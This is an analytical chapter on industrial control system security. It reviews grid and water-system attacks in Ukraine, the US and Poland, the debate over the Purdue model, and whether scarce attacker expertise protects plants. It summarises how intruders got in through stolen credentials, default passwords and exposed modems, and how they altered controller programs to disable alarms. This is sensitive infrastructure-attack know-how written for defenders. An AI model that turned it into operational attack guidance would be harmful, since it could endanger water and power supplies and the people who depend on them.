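The attacks on Ukraine's electricity grid are the best public test of these assumptions. On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at three regional distribution companies, in attacks that began within 30 minutes of each other. About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours. These were the first power cuts publicly acknowledged as the result of a cyberattack, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). Lee, Assante and their colleague Tim Conway wrote it with E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. They counted at least 27 disconnected substations and suspected the true number was higher. It almost certainly was, because one of the three companies alone had reported 30.

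The intruders had apparently been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. They first got into the office networks through infected email attachments, part of a wider campaign against Ukrainian organisations that spring. They then stole employees' credentials and entered the control networks through the companies' own remote access, which apparently lacked two-factor authentication. Investigators saw no sign that they had exploited a software flaw. Once inside the control networks, the attackers used the operators' screens to open the breakers and locked the operators out.

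SANS and E-ISAC concluded that the attackers caused the blackout by using the control system directly, and that the malware blamed in early reports had only helped them get in and slowed the repairs. The attackers also erased computers and ruined communication equipment at substations, so that staff could not reconnect the power remotely. At one company they flooded the call centre with thousands of calls. The companies restored service by switching to manual operation, but two months later they were still running with limited control.

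The main failure was the assumption that valid credentials mean a legitimate user. The intruders came in through a channel the companies had provided, using passwords the companies had issued. The boundary also let them control machines inside it from outside, through the systems' existing remote access features. Moving from the office network towards the breakers took them months, but the delay didn't help the companies, which do not appear to have been monitoring their control networks for intruders.

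SANS and E-ISAC plotted the attack on a Purdue diagram but cautioned that it did not show the victims' actual networks, so we cannot tell from it how well the companies had segmented them. The attack is therefore strong evidence against protecting a boundary with a password alone, but weaker evidence against segmentation in general. SANS and E-ISAC began their recommendations for network design with proper segmentation. They also suggested letting each operator's workstation control only part of the grid, so that an intruder who seized one could not switch off everything.

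The attackers also had to learn to operate three different supervisory systems, one at each company. SANS and E-ISAC judged that the attackers' greatest strength was their long reconnaissance and their coordination of the attack, more than their tools or technical skill. Both organizations were highly confident that the attackers had tested their methods beforehand, probably on their own equipment, but they inferred this from how smoothly the attack went. They had malware samples and some logs, but no recordings of network traffic from that day.

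### Ukraine, 2016: malware that operated the equipment

On 17 December 2016, attackers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour through a single transmission substation north of the city. The city lost about a fifth of the power it was using at that time of night. ESET, a Slovak security company, analysed the malware the following year and named it Industroyer. Dragos, which called it CRASHOVERRIDE, described it as the first malware designed to attack electric grids.

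In 2015, attackers opened the breakers through the operators' screens, but the 2016 malware could send commands to substation equipment without anyone at a screen. The equipment accepted these commands because its designers had expected only trusted machines to share its network. The assumption that devices inside a zone can trust one another failed most clearly. A stronger login for the operators would not have helped once the malware was sending its own commands.

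The preparation is harder to date than in 2015 because public accounts don't establish when the intruders first got in. Building the malware required specialised knowledge of how substations work, and ESET thought it would have been difficult to write and test without access to similar equipment. The resulting blackout was shorter than the one a year earlier. Slowik later argued, in a study for Dragos, that the attackers intended to cause lasting physical damage and failed because of their own errors. If he is right, the short blackout is an accurate measure of the attackers' ability, though they intended more harm.

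### Ukraine, 2022: two attempts in wartime

During Russia's full-scale invasion, attackers set a new version of the malware to run on 8 April 2022 against a Ukrainian energy company's high-voltage substations. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, working with ESET, stopped the attack before it could cut the power. The team dated the initial break-in to February at the latest, so the intruders had been inside for at least several weeks. They had configured the malware with details of its targets, which means they had got past the outer boundary and gathered site knowledge. But the defenders noticed the intruders before they could finish, so in this case the assumption that an intruder moves slowly enough to catch was correct.

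Another attack succeeded on 10 October 2022, causing a power cut that coincided with mass missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, published its investigation in November 2023. Mandiant blamed Sandworm, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence and also hold responsible for the blackouts of 2015 and 2016. The intruders were in the victim's network by June and may have had access to its supervisory system for up to three months. They operated the substations using functions of the control software already there, so this time they did not need purpose-built malware. Two days later they erased data in the victim's office network.

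Here too, the substation equipment was built to trust commands from the supervisory system, and the intruders had taken over a server that hosted that system. Mandiant could not determine how they first entered the office network, so its account is little help in judging the outer boundary. It estimated that they developed the industrial part of the attack in as little as two months.

That is much faster than the preparation in 2015, and investigators did not attribute the improvement to AI in any of these cases. The same group had presumably learned from practice, and it avoided building a special tool. The comparison is rough because investigators usually know only the latest date by which an intruder must have arrived. Still, it is a reason not to treat six months as the normal time to get through a layered network, since owners who plan on that much warning may not get it.

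### Is the model obsolete?

A different criticism is that data no longer moves up and down the hierarchy. Automation World's *Is the Purdue Model Still Relevant?* describes sensors that can send readings straight from level 0 to level 5. *Benefits of Adopting Secure Access Service Edge for Operational Technology Security*, from ISACA, an association of IT audit and security professionals, goes further, arguing that the six-level model becomes obsolete when the plant and the office each have their own direct connection to a cloud service.

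The waterworks could easily end up in this position. The maker of the dosing pump might offer a smart sensor that measures vibration and sends the readings to the maker's cloud service, which predicts when the pump will fail. The contractor might want to service the PLC from home. Both arrangements would save money, but they would not fit neatly into a chart where each level communicates only with its neighbours.

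Specialists debated the Purdue model's relevance at the S4 industrial security conference in 2019, and SANS summarises the arguments. Brad Hegrat said the model was essentially dead because "convergence killed it", meaning the merging of plant and office technology. Joel Langill, who defended the model, conceded that it was "probably dead" as a network architecture, but thought it still worth keeping because it explains why engineers created a hierarchy and how information moves through an organisation. SANS sides with Langill, arguing that plants still consist of sensors and actuators connected to controllers, which report to supervisory systems, even if some of those systems are now in somebody else's data centre.

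Mustard makes a stronger defence, arguing that the critics have misread a chart of functions as a chart of cables and buildings. Moving a stock-control program to the cloud changes where it runs but not what it does, so it stays at the same level. He also accepts a sensor at level 0 communicating directly with a monitoring system at level 3, as long as zones and conduits secure the link. In a plant designed to survive failures, the control loop has to stay on site. A cloud service may calculate a better chlorine set point, but the local PLC has to keep dosing when the internet connection drops.

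Mustard is right about what Williams designed, but his defence gives up much of what security specialists had wanted from the model. If the hierarchy allows a direct link from a sensor to a distant system, it does not protect the sensor, and the owner has to do so by restricting that link. Stouffer and colleagues' rule about neighbouring levels would forbid the link that Mustard allows, so the security version of the model has moved far from the original.

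Official guidance no longer depends much on the outcome of this argument. Stouffer and colleagues present the Purdue model as one of several ways to organise a network, alongside the ISA-95 levels and a three-tier design for internet-connected industrial equipment, and they allow owners to combine them. They also discuss zero trust, in which systems keep checking each request for access instead of trusting whoever is already inside. Zero trust addresses the failures in Ukraine more directly than another firewall would, but many PLCs and HMIs can't support it, and the checks could slow down equipment that has to respond quickly. Stouffer and colleagues therefore suggest using it mainly from level 3 upwards and in the DMZ, which leaves the oldest and most powerful equipment dependent on the surrounding network for protection.

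The NCSC's guidance of January 2026 focuses on connections more than levels. The NCSC asks owners to write a business case for each connection, explaining why they need it, what a compromise could do and which senior person accepts the risk. Because much industrial equipment is hard to update, the NCSC calls the boundary "the primary defence against external threats". It wants owners to build that boundary from modern parts they can patch or replace without stopping the plant. It also says that obsolete devices should never serve as security controls, and that putting them in a separate segment is only a temporary measure before replacement.

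The same guidance says monitoring and business systems should observe the plant without being able to command it. The vibration sensor at the waterworks could meet that requirement if it sent readings out and had no path to the PLC. The cloud service that adjusts the chlorine set point cannot meet it, because its purpose is to change what the PLC does. If the waterworks accepts the service anyway, the drawing should show the link as a conduit into level 1, and the owner should limit the set points that can pass through it.

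## Controllers that can be reached from the internet

Air gaps and network segmentation are meant to stop outsiders from sending messages to a controller. At thousands of sites, outsiders can do so because the controller is connected to the internet. Attackers have used such connections to disrupt American water systems, and others have damaged equipment at Polish wind and solar farms through poorly protected remote access. The best-known case, at Oldsmar in Florida, may not have been an attack.

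### Reachability and capability

Reachability is whether an attacker can send messages to a device, and capability is whether the attacker knows what to send to get a particular result. Suppose the contractor at the small waterworks fits a mobile modem to the dosing PLC so that he can check it from home. If the modem accepts connections from anyone, a teenager on another continent could find the PLC and lock the operators out of it without knowing that it doses chlorine. Raising the chlorine to a harmful level, and keeping it there unnoticed, would require the understanding of the process that Green and colleagues described.

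Some controllers are easier to reach from the internet than others. One PLC may accept commands from anyone who connects, while another may require a password or sit behind a remote access device that is itself on the internet. A password adds very little protection if it is still the factory default.

### Why controllers end up exposed

Several companies scan the internet for industrial equipment and publish what they find. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports an average of 134,000 exposed hosts running industrial control services and tools in early 2026, about 4 percent more than in 2024. North America had 38 percent of them. A host is a machine with its own internet address. A scan doesn't reveal whether a host runs a city's pumps or a test bench, so the figure doesn't show how many plants are vulnerable. A narrower search by Censys (2026) on 30 July found 4,148 hosts from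 Rockwell Automation, a large American maker of controllers, and 4,117 from one Siemens product range.

Years of official warnings have not reduced the overall number much. The security company Bitsight's own count stayed flat through 2025, and Bitsight's Pedro Umbelino concluded that "we aren't quite there yet" when he asked whether the warnings were working (Umbelino (2026), in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*). Rockwell equipment may be an exception. The April figures in Censys' *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* (2026) imply about 5,200 hosts worldwide. If Censys counted the same way in July, roughly a fifth had gone offline in under four months.

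The April figures also suggest that many controllers are exposed because their owners reach them remotely over mobile networks. Verizon's mobile network carried 49 percent of the exposed Rockwell hosts worldwide, and AT&T's carried another 13 percent. Water towers and pumping stations usually have no staff, so a modem saves a trip to the site. The modem also makes the owner hard to warn, because the address that a scanner sees belongs to the phone company.

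The owner often didn't install the modem. Many utilities hire an integrator, a company that designs and sets up control systems for its customers. CISA (2026) warned water utilities in July that modems installed by operators, vendors or integrators may be undocumented and missed by routine scans, even at organisations with mature security. An integrator can also repeat a mistake at every site it serves. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) notes that several victims had similar network setups from third parties.

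Another reason is a lack of money. Christopher Krebs, a former head of CISA, told a House committee in February 2021 that municipal utilities lack the resources for robust security programmes, and that this "is not their fault" (WUSF (2021)). He was speaking about Oldsmar, which he thought was probably typical.

### Oldsmar

At about 8 a.m. on 5 February 2021, an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, a Tampa suburb of about 15,000 people, saw someone log in to the control system remotely. He thought little of it because colleagues often did the same. At about 1:30 p.m., he saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, rise from 100 parts per million to roughly 11,000. Small doses of lye control the acidity of drinking water, but lye is also used in drain cleaner. The operator put the setting back at once. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment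 plant?* reconstructs these events from official accounts.

The county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, announced the incident three days later and blamed "a bad actor". He and the city's leaders said the public had never been in danger. The city manager, Al Braithwaite, said alarms monitoring the water's acidity would have alerted staff in time if the operator had missed the change (ASCE, *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments*, 2021). Investigators said the water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach anyone (Good Morning America). The mayor told the city council "there's no question" that the plant had been breached, but called the outcome a success story (ProPublica).

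For two years officials in Washington used Oldsmar as their main example of the danger to water supplies. Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, cited it at a budget hearing to support a billion-dollar grant programme. An Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) official mentioned it when announcing new security rules for water utilities in March 2023.

That same month Braithwaite, who had since left his job, gave a very different account, calling the episode a "non-event" that staff resolved in two minutes, according to Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023). He said the FBI had found no evidence of access from outside, and that the employee credited with catching the change had probably caused it himself by "banging on his keyboard". In April the FBI's Tampa office said only that it "was not able to confirm" that a targeted intrusion had started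 the incident. Its spokesperson did not say when the investigation had ended or why the bureau had not made its findings public, according to Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023). The sheriff's office said its own case was still open.

The FBI's statement is weaker than Braithwaite's version of it, because the FBI did not confirm an intrusion but did not rule one out either. Still, there is little public evidence for an attack, and a mistake is at least as plausible. Investigators publicly identified no suspect and never confirmed early reports about how an outsider got in. Soon after the event, WaterISAC suggested that someone may have meant to enter 110 or 111 and typed extra zeros. Published accounts differ on whether the setting reached 11,000 or 11,100, and this mistake could have produced either number.

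Some of the lessons hold whether the Oldsmar change was an attack or a mistake. The control software accepted a set point about 110 times the normal one, and would have accepted it from anyone using that screen. Remote logins were routine at the plant, so a stranger's would not have stood out. The operator, the acidity alarms and the long time water takes to reach the tap all protect against a typing error as well as a hostile command, as long as the attacker doesn't tamper with the alarms. The incident didn't test the alarms, though, because the operator acted first. Oldsmar shouldn't be listed as a confirmed attack, and it isn't evidence that outsiders wanted to poison a town or would have found it easy.

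### Aliquippa, 2023

In November 2023, a controller at a pumping station of the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, began displaying an anti-Israel message. Staff took the system offline and ran the station by hand, and customers did not lose water. The attack was part of a wider campaign against controllers made by Unitronics, an Israeli company. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory by the FBI, CISA and several other US agencies, reports at least 75 compromised devices.

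The agencies name the group as CyberAv3ngers and tie it to the cyber command of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which is a firm attribution by the standards of this field.

The attackers needed little expertise. SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* quotes Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs, who says they were "simply changing default passwords" and posting political messages. The FBI and CISA report that they also replaced the control programs on the devices. Still, an attacker can stop a controller from doing its job by replacing the whole program, without knowing what the job was. The attackers seem to have chosen the controllers because of the brand's nationality, and Aliquippa happened to own one.

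### Poland, 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snow and cold weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, compared the attacks to arson. In August 2026 it disclosed another attack from the same month, on a smaller heat and power plant that serves 50,000 residents.

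The physical effects were limited. The companies that run the local grids lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. At the large heating plant, security software blocked an attempt to erase the computers. The smaller plant was the worst affected. The attack shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats water for the plant's own use, which interrupted the joint production of heat and electricity. Its operators responded quickly and customers stayed warm, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026).

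The attackers needed modest skill to reach the farms' equipment. Each farm had a remote access device on the internet that didn't require multi-factor authentication, and much of the equipment behind it still had default passwords. Where an operator screen's default password had been changed, the attackers tried to break the new one, failed, and left the machine undamaged. CERT Polska notes that the industry commonly reuses passwords across many sites, so one stolen password may have given access to several farms. The attackers appear to have at least partly automated the damage.

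The heating plants were harder to attack. Intruders had been exploring the large plant, particularly its industrial systems, months before the attempt to erase its data, though CERT Polska could not confirm that the same people were behind both. The attackers entered the smaller plant through a private mobile network, a closed service that a phone company provides for one customer's devices. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that used this route. Nobody could have found the plant's controllers by scanning the public internet, but a configuration error, which turned out to be common in Poland, let any device on the private network communicate with any other.

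That finding matters beyond Poland because in July 2026 the FBI and CISA had listed private mobile networks among the ways to isolate a modem from attackers. The advice is sound only if the owner also checks which devices on the private network can reach one another.

Specialists disagree about who carried out the attack. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers used in it largely overlapped with those of Static Tundra, a group that analysts link to Russia's Federal Security Service (The Hacker News, 2026). ESET and Dragos attributed the attack to a different group with moderate confidence. CERT Polska saw some resemblance to the tools of Sandworm, the group blamed for the Ukrainian blackouts, but considered it too general to establish whether Sandworm took part.

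### Rockwell controllers, April 2026

The FBI and CISA published advisory AA26-097A on 7 April 2026 and expanded it on 22 July. Since at least March, attackers had been disrupting internet-connected controllers in local government, water and energy. The first version focused on Rockwell equipment, and the update added Siemens and Schneider Electric. The attackers altered control programs and falsified the data on operators' screens. A few victims had their operations disrupted and lost money, but the agencies do not name the victims or describe any physical damage.

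The agencies assess that an Iranian-affiliated group was responsible, and say the escalation was "likely" a response to Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel. They note that this campaign resembles the 2023 one but do not say that CyberAv3ngers carried it out, so the attribution is less specific than the one for Aliquippa.

Access was again easy, and the agencies stress that the attacks were opportunistic and relied on badly configured devices, not a newly discovered flaw. The next steps were harder. At one American site the attackers loaded a program that kept the controller's normal functions but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The agencies also report changes that disabled shutdowns and alarms, so that equipment could enter an unsafe state without any warning to the operators. Such selective changes require someone to work out which parts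 of a program keep the plant safe, whereas in 2023 the attackers had replaced the programs entirely.

Braithwaite had relied partly on alarms of this kind at Oldsmar. Only a limit outside the controller's program, such as a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose, would be unaffected.

### American water systems, summer 2026

The largest campaign so far became public at the end of July 2026. On 30 July, the FBI and EPA said that water utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents in the previous four days. According to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026), CISA said in late August that more than 100 internet-exposed water systems had been targeted in July, the first figure a federal agency had given for these attacks. By then, reports had come from at least a dozen states, and Minnesota had confirmed malicious activity at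 more than 30 community systems.

In most cases the agencies describe, the attackers locked the operators out and disconnected the controllers. The effects depended on what each controller did and whether staff could take over by hand. In Minnesota, the attack briefly shut down Braham's well and treatment plant, and two water towers and several sewage pumping stations in Plymouth lost their mobile connections (Cheek (2026), in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*). Parts of Clayton County, Georgia, temporarily lost water service, and officials were investigating the disruption as a possible cyberattack (Kann and Yamanouchi (2026), in *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?*).

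The FBI and EPA also list flooding and loss of pressure among the effects. Pressure normally keeps dirty groundwater out of buried pipes, so a utility that loses it may have to tell customers to boil their water. CISA confirmed that some utilities did so. In late August, eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* found no confirmed widespread contamination of drinking water.

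The attackers needed very little expertise for most of this. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many of the controllers were connected directly to a mobile modem, with no firewall or gateway in between. But at least one organisation found altered control programs at several of its sites, which suggests that some of the attackers did more than lock people out.

Attribution is much weaker here than for the other American campaigns. The FBI and EPA named no culprit. Minnesota's intelligence-sharing centre thought the activity matched the campaign in the April advisory, according to a WaterISAC memo described in Engadget's *Cyberattacks hit water facilities in seven states across the US*. Industry experts and some senior officials suspected Iran, but CPO Magazine reported in its coverage of CISA's guidance that the authorities had still not attributed the attacks to any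 group. The similarity in methods is poor evidence of a common attacker, because the method is simple and anyone who read the April advisory knew what kind of device to look for.

### Did a lack of interest protect these sites?

Exposed controllers have been easy to find for years, and most of their owners have never reported an attack. One explanation is that few people capable of attacking a small waterworks had any reason to. Criminals could make more money elsewhere, and governments had little to gain in peacetime.

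The timing supports this. The 2023 campaign began a month after war broke out between Israel and Hamas, and the agencies connect the 2026 escalation to fighting with Iran. The number of exposed hosts hardly changed in between, and locking operators out of a controller that had a default password was no harder in 2022 than in 2026. The most visible change was that somebody wanted to do it, and once they did, they reached more than 100 water systems in a month.

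But "spared" may be too strong for the earlier years. According to a federal alert summarised on the Virginia Department of Health's *Cybersecurity Awareness Month* page, pro-Russian activist groups have also broken into poorly secured control devices at water, food and energy sites, in some cases causing physical damage. If federal agencies took weeks to give a national figure for a wave as large as that of July 2026, smaller ones could easily have gone uncounted. A small utility that finds a frozen controller may also just restart it and never learn why it failed.

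Attackers' abilities were changing at the same time as their motives, so timing alone isn't enough to separate the effect of a new motive from that of better tools. The selective changes in the April campaign took more skill than anything reported from Aliquippa, and in August NSA and CISA warned of AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens controllers.

Lack of interest also can't fully explain why attackers haven't done more harm. The attackers of July 2026 were clearly interested, and they had access to controllers at many waterworks. They caused floods, dry taps and weeks of extra work, but no confirmed mass contamination. They may not have wanted to poison anyone, or operators and safety systems may have stopped them. They may also not have known how to contaminate the water, which would have required knowledge of each plant that a lockout does not. Nothing published so far distinguishes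 between these explanations.

The claim is therefore convincing for simple disruption, where attackers needed only a reachable controller and a motive, but unproven for deliberate physical harm. Site knowledge may also be getting easier to obtain. In late August 2026, attackers leaked nearly 850,000 files from Micro-Comm, a supplier to the water industry. A ransomware group called Barracuda, which says it works for profit, claimed responsibility. Calderone said the stolen material included system designs and individual customers' configurations.

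## Scarce expertise as an unstated defence

In July 2026, attackers could send commands to controllers at many American waterworks, but there is no confirmed case of them contaminating a town's water. One possible reason is that they didn't know how. The expertise barrier is the protection a site gets because few attackers have the skill to harm it. Network diagrams don't show it, but owners rely on it whenever they decide a plant is too obscure or too complicated for anyone to attack effectively.

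### What the barrier consists of

An attacker can have some kinds of expertise without others. Suppose an outsider wants to spoil the water at the small waterworks.

An attacker needs general intrusion skill to get into the office network and move towards the controllers. This is the most common kind of expertise, because ransomware gangs use it every day on businesses that have no machinery. It often amounts to using a stolen login. Dragos found compromised credentials for remote connections or relay computers in 73 percent of all the incidents it has responded to.

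An attacker also needs to understand industrial equipment, including how a PLC runs its program and why a safety system might override their commands. Control engineers learn this at work, but most intruders never have. Someone who has learned it can use it at many plants, since a few manufacturers supply much of the world's equipment.

Site knowledge is useful at only one plant. At the waterworks, the two operators and the contractor know most of it, and the rest is in drawings. An attacker could also get it from a supplier. SANS Institute's *Top Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* points out that engineering firms and other suppliers often hold detailed documentation for many sites, so a break-in at one supplier can expose dozens of owners.

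Access to test equipment lets an attacker rehearse. The makers of Stuxnet apparently needed a working copy of part of Natanz, with real uranium gas. An attacker targeting a single dosing pump could rehearse much of the attack with a second-hand PLC and a small pump, but no one can buy a second refinery to practise on.

The last component is patience and organisation. Somebody has to pay a team for months without results and keep its members from acting too early. The intruders in Ukraine managed this for more than six months before the 2015 blackout.

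These components can partly replace one another. An attacker with excellent drawings needs less rehearsal, and one who can experiment unnoticed on the live plant needs fewer drawings. The components can also come from different people. On 5 April 2026 a student in Taiwan halted four high-speed trains for 48 minutes by triggering an emergency alarm, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026). The student had the technical skill and bought radio equipment online, while an accomplice supplied some of the railway's settings, which the company had apparently not changed in 19 years. Together they had enough expertise to trigger an alarm designed to stop trains, but crashing one would have taken much more.

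### Secrecy, deterrence and lack of motive

The expertise barrier is different from secrecy of design, though people often confuse the two. Sivesind (2026), in *OT/ICS Report*, wrote that air gaps and the complexity of industrial sites had provided "a thin layer of security by obscurity". But complexity can protect a plant that has no secrets. Anyone can buy a textbook on refrigeration, and most readers still couldn't run a refrigeration plant or wreck one in a chosen way. Publishing a plant's design doesn't remove the expertise barrier, which lasts until attackers can use what they read.

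AI may bring those two moments closer together. In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, worries that attackers can now feed public technical drawings and process manuals to AI, so that "anyone determined enough" can learn about control loops. If she is right, published manuals are more useful to attackers than they used to be, because understanding them takes less training.

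Deterrence restrains people who could do harm but fear the consequences. TechTarget notes that even governments probably hold back because the country they attack could respond in kind. Deterrence does not stop an attacker who expects to stay anonymous.

Other people are capable of harm but have no reason to do it. In *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), an exchange of letters with Kello, the political scientist Jon Lindsay used box cutters as an example. Most people who own a box cutter never hurt anyone with it, because they would gain nothing. Al-Qaida's hijackers did want to hurt people, and Lindsay wrote that "we do not need a theory of box cutter warfare to explain why". Using a box cutter takes no skill, so a lack of skill can't be what normally keeps it harmless. Paddy Harrington of the research firm Forrester similarly told TechTarget that organised criminals want money and regard injuring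 people as bad for business.

Under all of these explanations, most plants will go unharmed in most years, so a plant's record of no harm can't show which of them has been protecting it. If expertise becomes easy to obtain, though, plants that the expertise barrier had protected should start to see attacks, while those protected by deterrence or indifference should see little change.

### Security levels in IEC 62443

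Owners rarely write down how much they rely on attackers' ignorance, but the IEC 62443 standards come close to requiring them to. Owners set a target security level for each zone and conduit, and the standards define each level by describing an attacker.

| Level | What it protects against | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accidental or casual misuse | – | – | – | – |
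| 2 | Deliberate misuse | Simple | Few | General | Low |
| 3 | Deliberate misuse | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to automation | Moderate |
| 4 | Deliberate misuse | Sophisticated | Extensive | Specific to automation | High |

The standards also define a level 0, which sets no requirements. They apply the levels to each technical requirement separately, so a zone may need a higher level for logins than for data confidentiality.

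Suppose the owner of the waterworks chooses level 2 for the zone that contains the dosing PLC. Level 1 would protect against a typing error like the one that may explain Oldsmar. Level 2 also protects against deliberate attackers with simple tools and general skills, which fairly describes the people who got in through a default password at Aliquippa. An owner who stops at level 2 is either predicting that nobody who understands controllers will attack or accepting the damage if somebody does.

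For a small town, relying on scarce expertise has been a reasonable risk. The risk assessment considers both how bad an attack would be and how likely it is, and attackers with automation skills were few and had more important targets. If such skills became common, the level 2 measures would still work as before, but the owner would no longer have this reason for stopping at level 2.

In the definitions, an attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation each rise or stay the same from one level to the next. This made sense when automation skills took years to acquire, because people who had them usually also had an employer, a budget and a serious purpose. No level describes an attacker with specialist skills but little money and only a passing interest, and a bored amateur with a capable AI agent might fit that description. This problem affects owners less if they choose levels mainly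 by how bad the worst outcome would be, whoever caused it.

The definitions also don't mention site knowledge, which was the greatest advantage of the attacker in one of the oldest cases on record.

### Maroochy Shire, 2000

In early 2000, sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia, kept failing, and engineers could not find out why. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel. The culprit was Vitek Boden, a former employee of the company that had installed the council's radio-controlled pumping equipment. The council had rejected him for a job. Police stopped his car in April and found a computer and radio equipment in it. A court sentenced him to two years in prison.

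The expertise barrier offered no protection against Boden. He knew the equipment and the site because he had helped to install the system. He had the right hardware, and he didn't need to rehearse because he could retry failed attempts, as he did for weeks. He needed almost no general intrusion skill, since he was using the system much as its installers had. He would be hard to classify under IEC 62443, which came later, because he had the skills of a level 3 or 4 attacker, the motivation of level 4 and the resources of level 2.

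A stranger would have found the same attack far harder, so the case is poor evidence about outsiders. But it shows that scarce expertise is no barrier to the people who build and maintain a plant. At the small waterworks, the contractor may be the only person who ever reprograms the PLC, so the plant depends on the one person who already has the expertise to attack it. Boden also had the advantage that the system was new, because staff at first blamed the failures on installation problems.

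### Triton, 2017

The 2017 Triton attack targeted a safety system at Petro Rabigh, a Saudi refinery and petrochemical complex. The attackers had skill and the backing of a large institution, but they were outsiders. In March 2022, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute affiliated with Russia's defence ministry. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* sets out the charges, which remain allegations.

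According to the indictment, Gladkikh and others broke into the refinery's systems between May and September 2017 and installed malware on its safety system. They designed the malware to stop the safety system from protecting the plant while everything appeared normal, which would have let them damage the refinery and injure people nearby. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice. In 2018 the group researched similar refineries in the United States and tried and failed to break into their owner's computers.

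The team clearly had general intrusion skill, although E&E News reported that a badly configured firewall had made its work easier. It also had rare knowledge of industrial equipment, since very few people can write software for a safety controller, and it had the support of an institute. But it did not know for certain how this particular safety system would react. Either the attackers had not rehearsed on a close enough copy or they were still learning on the real one. FireEye, the security company that investigated the attack, favoured the second explanation. According to SecurityWeek, it thought the attackers may have triggered the shutdown by accident while working out how to cause damage.

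The expertise still required was enough to defeat a professional team at the last step. The safety system also helped by shutting down the plant in response to the fault. FireEye noted that the refinery's mechanical protections would have limited the damage if the malware had worked.

Much of the protection that scarce expertise provides comes from clumsy attackers giving themselves away, so it also depends on defenders having the expertise to recognise attackers' mistakes. The refinery's staff missed the first one, blaming the June shutdown on a mechanical glitch, and called in investigators only after another shutdown in August, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article excerpted by InfoSec News. The delay gave the attackers about two more months to correct their work. Many plants today might do no better. Dragos says that 30 percent of its incident cases began with an operational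 problem the owner couldn't explain, and that 82 percent of organisations have no clear rule for when such a problem should lead to a security investigation.

### Lviv, 2024

In freezing weather in January 2024, more than 600 apartment buildings in the Ukrainian city of Lviv lost their heating for almost two days. Dragos described the case publicly that July and linked it to FrostyGoop, malware it had discovered in the spring. The attackers caused controllers at the municipal heating company to work from false measurements. Investigators found signs that the intruders had entered the company's network about nine months before the attack.

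FrostyGoop was a simple, general-purpose tool that could send ordinary commands to equipment from many manufacturers, and contained no model of how a heating network behaves. Its makers needed some knowledge of industrial equipment, but far less than the Triton team. The intruders needed general intrusion skill and enough site knowledge to find the right controllers, and they were either patient or left their access unused for months. Nothing public shows whether they rehearsed. They had less work to do because the network was poorly segmented.

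They succeeded with so little because stopping a heating network in a Ukrainian winter is harmful in itself. A refinery can stop safely, so an attacker who wants to destroy one has to keep it running in a dangerous state despite its safety systems. The expertise an attacker needs therefore depends on whether an interruption is itself dangerous. The waterworks is vulnerable to both kinds of attack. Stopping its pumps takes little knowledge and leaves the town without water once the tank empties, while overdosing the chlorine without anyone noticing takes a great deal.

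### The case that know-how still limits the damage

Lindsay made the best-known academic argument that attacks like these are hard, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013). He was responding to what he called the Cyber Revolution thesis, which holds that the internet favours weak attackers over strong states, that attack is getting easier and defence harder, and that anonymity undermines deterrence. He concluded that Stuxnet supported nearly the opposite view. He argued that the complexity of turning malware into a weapon made attack harder, and defence more feasible, than most people appreciated, and that any advantage went mainly to strong states.

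In the 2014 exchange, he said the American government had reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That sum covered more than Stuxnet but excluded the staff, equipment and experience the intelligence agencies already had. The attack also took years of planning and reconnaissance. Iran had spent little on defence and had left default passwords and known software flaws in place. On this account, the money went largely on site knowledge, rehearsal and organisation, because Iran's security was weak enough to breach without much intrusion skill.

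However, Stuxnet may be a poor guide to how difficult other attacks are. Its makers wanted to damage a guarded plant gradually, for years, without anyone realising. Few attackers aim for that much, and the people who cut off Lviv's heating evidently did not. Lindsay also wrote in 2014 that Stuxnet was the only known cyberattack to have damaged physical infrastructure, which is no longer true. Aanonsen (2025), in *Stuxnet, revisited (again)*, argues that this one exceptional operation still shapes what people regard as strategically relevant in cyber operations. That is a reason for caution for those who took Stuxnet as a sign that cyberwar is easy, and also for those who, like Lindsay, took it as proof that it is hard.

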